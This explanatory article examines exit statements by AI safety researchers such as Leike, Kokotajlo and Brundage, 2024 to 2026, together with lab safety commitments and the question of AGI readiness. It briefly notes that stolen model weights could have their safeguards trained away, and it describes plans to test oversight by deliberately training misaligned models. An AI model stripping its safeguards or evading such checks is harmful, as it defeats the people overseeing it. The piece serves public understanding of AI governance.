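# "Nobody is ready for AGI": the warning in AI safety researchers' exit statements, 2024 to 2026

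## What "ready for AGI" means, and what the companies had promised by 2024

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The few companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier labs, are trying to build it. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs employ researchers to keep the technology safe. Much of that work is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Since 2024, several of these researchers have resigned and said publicly that their company, every company, or the world at large is not ready for the systems being built.

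They usually do so in an exit statement, a public text in which someone leaving a company explains the departure or comments on it. It may be a few lines on social media, a letter to colleagues or a long essay. Miles Brundage, who resigned in October 2024 as OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, posted his farewell message to colleagues alongside an essay of several thousand words. *End of an Era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, reprints the message. A list in NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* starts with Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and continues to Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, who all left in 2026. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that others had resigned from AI labs with similar warnings before Coxon.

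The researchers who left do not all mean the same thing by AGI, and neither do the labs. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In a later post on planning for AGI, OpenAI wrote more loosely of systems "generally smarter than humans". Fortune (2024) pointed out that not all researchers accept OpenAI's definition, and that Google DeepMind had published a quite different scale of progress. The disagreement has grown as the models have improved. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Two months later Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, counted only intellectual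 tasks that people do on a computer, and by that narrow definition he judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" there. Anyone who warns that time is short needs to say what they mean by AGI, because the time left depends on the definition.

### Four questions to put to a warning

"Nobody is ready for AGI" can carry several quite different claims. Four questions separate them.

1. Who is unready: the speaker's employer, the whole industry, or the world?
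2. What kind of claim is it? "Not ready now" is about the present: some necessary preparation is still undone. "Not on track" is about the future: the remaining preparation will take longer than the time left. An outcome forecast is a claim that some stated harm will or may happen, often with a date or a probability.
3. Ready in what respect: technical method, company practice and security, law and institutions, or society?
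4. On what grounds: inside knowledge, public evidence, or the speaker's own judgement?

Brundage defines readiness as being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially, which covers every item under the third question. A company can do well on one item and badly on another. For example, a lab that found a reliable way to align its model would still be unready on security if someone could steal the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The thief could probably undo the alignment. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) estimated that a thief could almost certainly train such safeguards away for under 1% of what the model had cost to train.

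Even perfect security at every lab would not make the rest of the world ready for AGI. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), wrote that no lab can ensure a good future alone, and gave the example of models that make it easier to create a new pathogen. Defending against such a pathogen takes countermeasures across a whole society, which a software company cannot supply. A researcher who leaves a lab and calls the world unready may therefore not be criticizing the lab.

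The grounds for a warning need the most care. Inside knowledge is strong evidence on matters that only insiders can see, such as whether a team received the computers its managers promised. It is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, and very weak evidence about whether a legislature will pass a bill in time. People who leave have also had reasons to shade what they say. According to Obsolete, OpenAI had since at least 2019 required its departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements or lose their vested equity, which was often most of their pay. Because of these agreements, which came to light only in May 2024, the silence of people who left before then is poor evidence that they were content.

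Even departing employees who are free to speak have to consider the effect of their words. Obsolete suggests that harsh public criticism puts pressure on a lab but also discourages safety-minded recruits, which gives someone who still hopes the lab will change a reason to be gentle. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, wants staff to object loudly and sometimes quit publicly, partly because companies fear that people will decide they are "the bad guys" and stop joining or staying. A mild statement can therefore come from someone very worried, so its tone is weak evidence of conditions inside the lab.

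### Unready today and late tomorrow

"Not ready now" means that preparation for AGI is unfinished, while "not on track" means that finishing it would take longer than the time left before AGI.

A lab with three years of work left (R = 3) is unready today. It is on track to finish with two years to spare if AGI is five years away (T = 5), but it will finish a year late if AGI is two years away (T = 2). Nobody could tell which case applies by inspecting the lab, because the two cases differ only in T.

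Because T cannot be negative, anyone who is not on track is also not ready now. But someone who is not ready now may still be on track, and many disputes about these warnings arise because a critic takes "we have not finished" to mean "we will be too late". The two claims become equivalent when T reaches 0, so if Huang and Brockman are right that AGI is already here, any preparation still missing is already overdue.

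If R is greater than T, AGI will arrive before the preparation is done. Whether anyone will be hurt also depends on what is missing and how the systems behave, so someone can think a lab is badly behind and still expect people to escape harm by luck.

R also depends on the answers to the other questions. Suppose a lab is one year from an adequate alignment method and its government is three years from an adequate law. If the two efforts run in parallel, R is 1 for the lab and 3 for the country, because the country needs both and the law takes longer. With T = 2, the lab is on track but the country is not.

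Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how long preparing for it will take. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, used to expect AGI in three to five years, but by October 2026 he expected it in two to three, NDTV reported. A lab that needed three more years to prepare would have finished in time anywhere in the old range, though only just if AGI arrived in three years. In the new range, it would finish just in time if AGI took the full three years, and late otherwise.

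Published estimates of R are rarer. The closest is in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, and OpenAI said it could arrive "this decade". Four years from July 2023 is July 2027, two and a half years before the decade ends. Work that kept to this schedule would finish in time if superintelligence came late in the decade, but not if it came in 2026. The company called the goal incredibly ambitious, and it covered only technical method. OpenAI also wrote that it had no solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. It had therefore said publicly that it was not ready, at least for superintelligence and on technical method, almost a year before its safety researchers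 began leaving in numbers.

Racing can shorten T when each lab hurries out its next model for fear of the others, and lengthen R when staff and computers move from safety work to products. OpenAI worried about this early. The OpenAI Charter expressed concern about a competitive race late in AGI development "without time for adequate safety precautions", which would mean R is greater than T. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years.

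OpenAI made a counterargument in its planning post, saying that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If that holds generally, some of the preparation cannot begin until the capability exists, and slowing everything down would not increase that part of R. The company still expected that AGI projects would at some point need to agree to slow down, if only to give society time to adapt.

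A lab that slows down alone has a harder problem, because it delays its own AGI but not anyone else's. In November 2026, OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that September "at a real competitive cost", and that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs kept to comparable standards.

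OpenAI relied on iterative deployment to prepare society for AGI. It would release AI systems in steps, starting with weaker ones, and fix problems as they appeared. People, policymakers and institutions would learn from the early systems while the stakes were low, and using each system would prepare them for the next. This works only if each system is a small enough advance on the last and society has enough time to adapt between releases.

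### The promises of 2023

Between July and December 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic published three sets of commitments, and later leavers could hold their employers to them.

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, to be led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The company pledged to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over the next four years. Compute is the processing power that AI research runs on. The words "to date" fixed the pledge to the amount OpenAI had secured by then, so if its total compute later grew tenfold, the pledge would come to 2% of the new total.

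The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it at great scale. OpenAI's reason was that its existing methods depended on people judging a model's answers, and people cannot reliably judge the work of something much smarter than they are. The team would therefore use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the models, and train some misaligned models on purpose to test whether its checks caught them. It would succeed if its evidence convinced the wider machine learning and safety community. OpenAI did not promise to stop or delay anything if the team failed, and hoped only that the findings would let everyone "plan appropriately".

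Anthropic made that missing promise on 19 September, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It credits the idea of such policies to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and says it was the first major AI company to publish one. The policy concerns catastrophes, which Anthropic defines as events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 models pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe. ASL-2 models, which included Anthropic's own Claude 2, show early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet useful in practice. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows low-level autonomy.

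Each level has its own requirements. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would have to secure its weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them and that even states could do so only at significant expense. Before deploying one, it would have to have world-class experts try and fail to get help from it in causing a catastrophe. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would pause training, delay release, or both. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. The company also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

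The pause depended on noticing the danger in time, so Anthropic built in a margin. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (processing power adjusted for better training methods), and it aimed to have the tests trigger a warning at about one-sixth of the danger threshold. If the threshold were 60 units, the warning would come at 10. A model that passed at 9 would next be tested at 36, still below 60. If a test triggered a warning and the safeguards for the next safety level were missing, training would stop while Anthropic worked out whether the warning had been too cautious. If a model had already crossed the threshold, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its senior executives would consider deleting them.

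Anthropic had not defined ASL-4 and committed only to doing so before it reached ASL-3. In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic (2023) warned that ASL-4 safeguards might need assurance methods that were still unsolved research problems.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. It opens with the company's view that the scientific study of catastrophic AI risk had "fallen far short of where we need to be". OpenAI would grade the risk of every frontier model from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously. A model rated medium in cybersecurity might more than double a skilled attacker's speed on key tasks, while one rated critical could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity, across all software projects, with no human help.

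Testers would grade each model twice, once in the most dangerous form they could produce and once with its safeguards in place. OpenAI would release a model only if its grade with safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that grade was high or below. Because strong safeguards take time to build, the company also promised to forecast the grades. In one worked example, staff predict a critical cybersecurity grade within six months, and OpenAI halts training of that model until its safeguards can hold the risk at high. A Preparedness team would report every month to a Safety Advisory Group, which would make recommendations to the chief executive or a delegate. That person could decide without the group, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI also committed to audits by independent outsiders and safety drills at least once a year, partly to find out how its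 procedures would hold up under commercial pressure.

Each company promised to hold its own models at a threshold until the safeguards for the next step existed, however long that took, so neither framework depended on guessing T correctly. A company that kept this promise would have its safeguards ready in time, though it might fall behind its rivals. Each company judged its own compliance, and its promise did not bind anyone else. A departing researcher who says the company broke its promise can cite a specific sentence and date, and outsiders can at least ask for the evidence. No comparable document exists for the claim that "the world is not ready", since nobody had promised that it would be.

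Both companies kept the right to rewrite their rules. OpenAI called its framework a living document. Anthropic needed its board's approval for changes, and could loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were scaling up recklessly enough to threaten global catastrophe. OpenAI replaced its text in April 2025 with a new *Preparedness Framework*, and was rewriting it again in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic has since removed its pledge to halt development if it fails to control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

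## May to September 2024: OpenAI leavers say their company is not ready

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in the middle of May 2024, ten months after the company pledged computing power to the team. They left in the week OpenAI released its new flagship model, GPT-4o. Sutskever wrote in his farewell that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". On 17 May, Leike gave a much darker account in a thread on X. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported on the thread the same day.

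### Leike's thread

Leike had been head of alignment until the day before he posted. He wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. But he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", and the disagreement had reached a breaking point.

Leike's main complaint was that OpenAI should be spending much more of its "bandwidth" on getting ready for the next generations of models. He listed security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, adversarial robustness (making a model hold up against people who try to trick it), alignment of both ordinary and superintelligent systems, confidentiality, and societal impact. His own team covered only one of these eight items. Most of the others also matter for ordinary commercial models, so a reader could doubt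 that superintelligence was coming and still find the list reasonable.

He called these problems hard to get right and was "concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there". That is a "not on track" claim, with the next generations of models as its deadline. OpenAI chooses when to release its models, so it could meet that deadline by solving the problems faster or by delaying release. Leike gave no date for AGI and no estimate of how much work remained. He was well placed to judge that, at least on alignment, but readers had to take his judgement on trust.

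His best-supported complaint was about compute. He wrote that for some months his team had been "sailing against the wind", sometimes struggling for compute, and that the research was getting harder to do. OpenAI had published a figure for the compute it promised the team, so reporters could check this complaint. Fortune (2024) reported within days that the team never received the promised compute. Five people familiar with the team's work supported Leike's account and said the problem had worsened after November 2023, when the board fired Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour, and then took him back. According to a TechCrunch report collected in a forum post, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, OpenAI often turned down the team's requests for compute.

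No figure came out until April 2026, when the New Yorker reported that the team had received about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. That is between a twentieth and a tenth of the promised 20%, if both percentages refer to the same total. OpenAI could have replied that its pledge ran until July 2027 and set no yearly schedule. That defence became hard to sustain once it disbanded the team and spread its members across other research groups, as it confirmed on the day of Leike's thread.

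Leike also wrote that in recent years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". This became the most quoted line of the thread, but it is much harder to check than his complaint about compute. He did not name a product that OpenAI had released too early or a safety process it had skipped. He also did not accuse the company of breaking its Preparedness Framework, which was then five months old.

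Towards the end, Leike wrote that building machines smarter than people was inherently dangerous and that OpenAI was taking on an enormous responsibility on behalf of all humanity. "We are long overdue in getting incredibly serious about the implications of AGI," he added. By calling this overdue, he was also saying that OpenAI was not ready at the time. "We" could mean the whole field, but he went on to demand that OpenAI become a "safety-first AGI company". He addressed his closing lines to its employees, asking them to act with the gravitas their work deserved and telling them he believed they could change the culture.

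Leike's thread was only about OpenAI, and he did not say whether other labs were doing better or whether governments had prepared. He seems to have thought that OpenAI could still catch up, since otherwise he would have had little reason to appeal to its staff.

Sutskever's confidence is hard to reconcile with Leike's worry, since the two had run the same team. But Sutskever's farewell is weak evidence of what he thought in private. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker obtained secret memos he had compiled about Altman, one of which starts with a list of patterns in Altman's behaviour, with "Lying" as the first item.

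### What Altman and Brockman conceded

Altman replied the same day that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do" (quoted in Manila Bulletin), and promised a longer post. That post, signed by Altman and Greg Brockman, appeared on Saturday 18 May. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reprints it in full.

The two men conceded that much preparation was unfinished, which meant that OpenAI was not yet ready. They wrote that delivering more capable systems safely would take "an enormous amount of foundational work" and solutions to hard problems such as scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. They expected the future to be harder than the past and said that nobody had a proven playbook for reaching AGI.

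They did not concede that it was off track. They wrote that they did not know when OpenAI would reach its safety bar for releases, "and it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". Like the Preparedness Framework, this promise covered only OpenAI's own models. It also depended entirely on the company's willingness to put safety ahead of products, which Leike had questioned.

They did not directly answer his other complaints. They did not mention the team's compute, say whether safety had been given less priority than products, or explain why they had broken up the Superalignment team. Instead, they said OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI so that the world could prepare, called early for international governance, and put a great deal of work into releasing GPT-4 safely. Their reply "doesn't really say anything", according to the forum post that collected the week's news. That criticism is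 fair on the specific complaints but too harsh overall, because Altman and Brockman had put in writing that a release could be delayed for safety.

Outsiders disagreed about how much to infer from this. A critic in Lawfare thought the best explanation was that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. Leike had not gone that far, and his thread also fits a milder explanation. A company can take a risk seriously and still give its computers to the teams that bring in money, especially if it fears a competitor.

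Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) said the resignations were at least as likely to be the last dissent over the company's strategy of moving fast as a sign of a larger divide inside it. Axios also reported critics' objection that OpenAI had never clearly defined AGI or said how it would know when it had achieved it. That objection weakens any claim about how far behind preparation for AGI is, but it hardly affects Leike's list, which he tied to the next models rather than to AGI. The strongest sceptics doubted that ever larger models would lead to AGI at all. Others thought that talk of doom drew attention away from discrimination, scams and lost jobs.

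### Kokotajlo: "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022 to forecast AI progress, resigned in April 2024, a month before Leike. He made a broader claim than Leike in an email to his team, part of which the New York Times published in June: "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready." He added that he was concerned OpenAI was rushing forward regardless and rationalizing it.

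Kokotajlo wrote that sentence six months before Miles Brundage made his better-known statement that no frontier lab was ready and neither was the world. In an email to colleagues, "we" most naturally means OpenAI, so Kokotajlo was speaking of one company and the world, while Brundage included every frontier lab. Kokotajlo widened his criticism in a June statement printed by the New York Post (2024), saying that OpenAI "and others" had adopted a "move fast and break things" approach. But that criticism was about attitude, and a reckless lab might still be well prepared.

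Kokotajlo gave a different reason for resigning. His profile on the forum LessWrong says he quit OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". This is a prediction about the company's conduct, and good safeguards alone would not answer it, because the company could overrule them. He told Vox that he had joined with substantial hope that OpenAI would act more responsibly as AGI came closer, but that it slowly became clear to many of the staff that it would not.

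He based this partly on what he had seen and heard inside the company. OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models for major risks before release, but Kokotajlo said that the company's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. He gave the example of a 2022 test in India of a new version of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after learning of the tests. A Microsoft spokesperson disputed this when the Times ran the story, saying that the tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first GPT-4 release in early 2023. Kokotajlo heard the most damaging part second-hand, so the episode is weaker evidence than Leike's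 complaint about his own team's compute.

In 2023 Kokotajlo told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety", meaning it should spend more time and resources on guarding against AI's risks and less on improving its models. According to Kokotajlo, Altman claimed to agree, but nothing much changed.

He also put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50%, although in an earlier job he had predicted that it might arrive in 2050. He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. His argument depends heavily on the AGI forecast, because it leaves little time to prepare. Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, three leading AI researchers whom the press contrasted with Kokotajlo that summer, thought AGI was decades away and the talk of an AI threat to humanity overhyped. On that timeline, unfinished preparation would be no cause for alarm. Kokotajlo's AGI forecast runs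 through 2027, so it is too early to judge.

He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which would have barred him from criticizing the company, and was prepared to give up equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. This is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it does not make his forecasts more accurate.

Kokotajlo also helped organize an open letter that month asking AI companies for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers. Most of the signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and one current and one former Google DeepMind employee also signed. One signer, William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI in February, said he had not signed up for an attitude of putting things out into the world, seeing what happened and fixing them afterwards. That is an unfriendly description of iterative deployment, which OpenAI had presented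 as a way to prepare society.

The group doubted that self-regulation would be enough to prepare for more powerful AI, and called on lawmakers to act. Kokotajlo wanted a "democratically accountable, transparent governance structure" in charge of AGI development instead of a few private companies racing in secret. He therefore saw the lack of public control over the labs as a large part of the world's unreadiness.

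### From about 30 to about 16

In August Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained, according to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Besides Sutskever and Leike, Goldman named eight people who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman. Kokotajlo did not think anyone had coordinated the exits. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said.

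OpenAI sent Goldman a statement the day after the article appeared. The company said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk, and welcomed rigorous debate. It did not confirm or dispute the figure of 16 in the statement. It had sent the New York Times nearly the same words in June.

A fall of that size can make the preparation take longer. If the remaining work would take one person 60 years and could be divided freely, thirty people would finish in two years and sixteen in three years and nine months. If AGI were three years away, the departures alone would put a company that had been on track behind schedule. Real research does not divide so neatly, and losing people like Leike and Schulman could delay the work by more than this estimate.

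But nobody had said how many researchers the job needed, so Kokotajlo's count cannot show that 30 was enough or that 16 was too few. The count was also rough, and he had left the company four months earlier, though he still had friends working on AGI safety there. Some of the researchers who stayed had moved to other teams, where they could do similar work, and other staff worked on the safety of existing models. Kokotajlo also could not speak for everyone's reasons for leaving.

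The count also covers only OpenAI. Obsolete notes that Schulman went to Anthropic. When a safety researcher moves between labs, the first lab becomes less ready, but the second may become more ready, and the industry may lose little. The 30-to-16 figure is therefore some evidence about OpenAI but almost none about the world's readiness.

Kokotajlo also told Goldman he suspected that many of the leavers shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready "to handle all that entails". He described a chilling effect on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was fit to publish. If he was right, it would also have been harder for other labs and governments to prepare, because researchers could not describe the dangers in public.

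He was also disappointed that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to put guardrails on the most powerful AI models. As he remembered it, the plan in 2022 was for the industry to assess long-term risks and make voluntary commitments about dangerous thresholds, and for lawmakers to use the results as a template. He called the company's opposition "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan. By his account, OpenAI was helping to keep the government unprepared as well. Critics of the bill would answer that it would have stifled innovation and punished developers instead of addressing particular uses of AI.

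A headcount also doesn't show how much authority safety staff have. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from head of the Preparedness team to work on AI reasoning, without announcing the change. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". Mądry stayed at the company, so a count of departures would not include him.

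In late May OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman among its members, to make recommendations to the board on critical safety decisions. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) described it as a new team with the same charge as the Superalignment team, which Altman had dismantled. But the Superalignment team did research on unsolved problems, while the committee was to advise on decisions. A committee can hold back a model that is not safe enough, but it cannot supply the missing research. In September OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had joined its board the month before, would chair the committee. Altman was no longer a member, which ended the awkward arrangement of a chief executive helping to review his own company's safety decisions.

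## October 2024: Miles Brundage says no lab is ready and neither is the world

On Wednesday 23 October 2024, Miles Brundage announced that he would leave OpenAI that Friday. His essay *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* gives his reasons as answers to questions he expected people to ask. One was how OpenAI and the world were doing on AGI readiness, which he answered in four short paragraphs. Most reporters quoted the first, a single sentence, but the other three affect what it means.

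### A policy researcher's reasons for leaving

Brundage had worked at OpenAI for more than six years, first as a research scientist on its policy team, then as head of policy research, and finally as senior adviser for AGI readiness. In that role he advised the executives and the board. He had a doctorate from Arizona State University in the human and social dimensions of science and technology, and had done research at Oxford and worked at the US Department of Energy. He knew OpenAI's release procedures well because his teams had started the external red-teaming programme, in which outsiders probe a model for flaws, and led the work on the first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and how the company tested for them.

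He gave three reasons for leaving, which he said he could not easily rank. One was that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He accepted that a company may reasonably limit what its researchers publish, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own rules, but "for me the constraints have become too much". Two months earlier, Kokotajlo had described a chilling effect on research into the risks of AGI. Brundage's complaint is consistent with that but milder, since he did not say that OpenAI had blocked a particular paper or wanted to hide a danger.

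He also wanted to be less biased. He thought it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there every day, and that people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake.

He also left because he had done much of what he set out to do. In his last job at OpenAI, he had come to distinguish the company's readiness to handle increasingly powerful AI from the world's readiness to manage it, including by regulating OpenAI. He had already told the executives and the board "a fair amount" about the company's gaps, and he thought he could do more about the world's gaps from outside the company.

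Unlike Kokotajlo, Brundage did not give a loss of confidence in OpenAI as a reason for leaving. His resignation is therefore weak evidence that he thought the company was behaving badly, and his text has to be judged on its content. He planned to start or join a nonprofit working on AI policy. OpenAI offered the nonprofit funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones, with no right to review its publications in advance. He had not decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or look as if it did. He went on to found the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, according to Lawfare's short profile, *Miles Brundage*.

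### The end of the AGI Readiness team

OpenAI disbanded Brundage's AGI Readiness team as he left. The team had advised OpenAI on its capacity to handle increasingly powerful AI and on the world's readiness to manage it, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW, *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness’ resigns*. The economists moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members went to various teams. Brundage was working with his colleague Josh Achiam to transfer some projects to a new Mission Alignment team.

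Brundage did not explain why his team was broken up. OpenAI did not either, as the German technology site heise noted in an article translated as *Artificial General Intelligence*. It is unclear whether his departure led to the break-up or resulted from it.

The staff kept their jobs, so OpenAI need not have lost any researchers through the reorganisation itself. But Brundage did not say who would now advise the executives and the board on whether the company was ready overall. People on different teams can each do good work on part of that question without anyone being responsible for answering the whole of it.

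CTech reported in 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded both the AGI Readiness and the Mission Alignment teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* lists AGI Readiness as the second of three safety structures that the company dissolved, after Superalignment and before Preparedness. Achiam had also left by then. Any project that moved from Brundage's team to Achiam's therefore lost its team twice in about two years.

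### The readiness passage, sentence by sentence

In the opening sentence of his answer, which made the news, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. His claim was broader than the one Kokotajlo had made in April because it covered OpenAI, its competitors and everyone else.

He then wrote that he did not think this was "a controversial statement among OpenAI's leadership". He had been advising those leaders, so he was well placed to know. Altman and Brockman had also publicly conceded in May that an enormous amount of foundational work remained, and several lab executives said much the same in 2026. Brundage thanked Altman, among many others, for input on earlier versions of the essay. Altman therefore had a chance to object, though the public doesn't know which version he read or what he said about it.

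Readers could find this reassuring, since the company was not hiding anything and its leaders understood the situation. But it is also worrying, because if the leaders already agreed that OpenAI was unready, another warning would tell them nothing new. They were building more capable models anyway, presumably because they expected to be ready in time or thought it would achieve little if only OpenAI stopped.

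In the same sentence, Brundage said that being "on track to be ready at the relevant time" was a different question from being ready now. In the terms of the first section, he said that R, the time the remaining preparation needs, was greater than zero, but he deliberately did not say whether it was greater than T, the time left before AGI. His statement therefore does not imply that OpenAI was going to be too late.

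He added in brackets that he thought the remaining gaps were substantial enough that "I'll be working on AI policy for the rest of my career". This is the closest he came to estimating R, and it sounds like decades. Elsewhere in the essay, he expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks within "the next few years at most", and he thought it likely that within years, not decades, AI could make enough economic growth possible for people to retire early and live well. If preparation takes decades and the danger arrives in a few years, the world is not on track to be ready in time.

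That inference is weak, because people who work on policy don't stop when a field reaches an acceptable standard. Traffic engineers, for example, still spend whole careers on road safety, which doesn't mean the roads are unready for cars. Brundage may have meant only that AI will need governing for a long time. Still, the remark shows that he thought the gaps were large, which "not ready" alone would not have shown.

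He ended this part with the factors that would decide whether the company and the world were on track:

- how the culture of safety and security develops over time;
- how regulation changes the incentives of organisations;
- how fast capabilities turn out to grow, and how hard safety turns out to be;
- various other factors, which he did not name.

The speed of progress sets T, and the difficulty of safety sets much of R. A good safety culture can shorten R by putting more people and computers on safety work, and can lengthen T by making a company willing to wait. Regulation can do both for every company at once. Of these factors, Brundage assessed only safety culture, saying that recent additions to OpenAI's board were steps in the right direction. He gave no names, but Zico Kolter had joined the board that August. Brundage thought the outcome depended partly on decisions nobody had made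 yet, so it was reasonable for him not to predict it.

### A definition without a finishing line

Brundage thought "AGI" was an overloaded term that made people think in terms of before and after. He used "ready for AGI" to mean, roughly, being able to develop, deploy and govern "increasingly capable AI systems" in a safe, secure and beneficial way.

This definition is very broad. A safe and secure system can still benefit only a few people. A company can develop a system well and deploy it badly, and governing AI is mostly a job for governments. The world is ready in Brundage's sense only if companies and governments get all of this right.

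The phrase "increasingly capable" also sets no end point. His team had been working on a scale of AI levels to replace the single threshold. According to Al-Sibai's Futurism article *OpenAI’s AGI Czar Quits, Saying the Company Isn’t ready*, OpenAI's scale had five steps, ending with AI that can do the work of an organisation. OpenAI believed it was close to the second step, human-level reasoning.

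On such a scale, "are we on track?" needs a separate answer for each step. Suppose a company is two years from step three, whose safeguards need one more year of work, and four years from step five, whose safeguards need five more. The company is on track for step three but will be a year late for step five.

A definition this wide makes "nobody is ready" very easy to defend, because it is hard to imagine every lab and government ever finishing its preparations for AI systems that keep improving. This probably helps explain why OpenAI's leaders would not dispute the claim. It is informative only when someone specifies what is missing and how long it will take to supply.

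Brundage described several ways in which the world was unprepared. He thought existing proposals for handling international competition over AI were either bad, such as racing another country as fast as possible, or vague, such as "CERN for AI", a reference to the physics laboratory run jointly by European countries. Companies had no good way to prove to outsiders that their systems were safe without exposing trade secrets, a problem he compared to the difficulty of verifying arms control agreements. Public debate lagged behind the industry. It had become increasingly clear inside the labs that models do better with more computing power during use, not only during training, but outside researchers had only just begun to ask seriously what this meant for policy. He also thought no country was politically or culturally prepared for a time when people might not have to work for a living.

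Some of this preparation needs new ideas, and nobody can say how long those will take. But Brundage thought that in some cases only awareness or political will was missing, and gave the example of two US agencies that Congress could simply fund. Legislators could close such a gap in one budget or leave it open for years. California had just left one open when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, 24 days before Brundage's announcement. Obsolete calls SB 1047 the first major binding AI safety bill in the United States.

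Brundage supported his claim about the world with public evidence. He based his claim about OpenAI on inside knowledge and kept the details to himself. He had never worked at the other labs, so for them he made a general argument about incentives. A company pays for all of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit, because much of the harm from an unsafe system would fall on other people. A company that wants to be careful also cannot tell whether its competitors are being careful, so it assumes they are neglecting safety and feels pressure to do the same. He granted that commercial incentives sometimes favour safety, but thought it irresponsible to rely on them, especially for risks that are new, unlikely or spread over many people.

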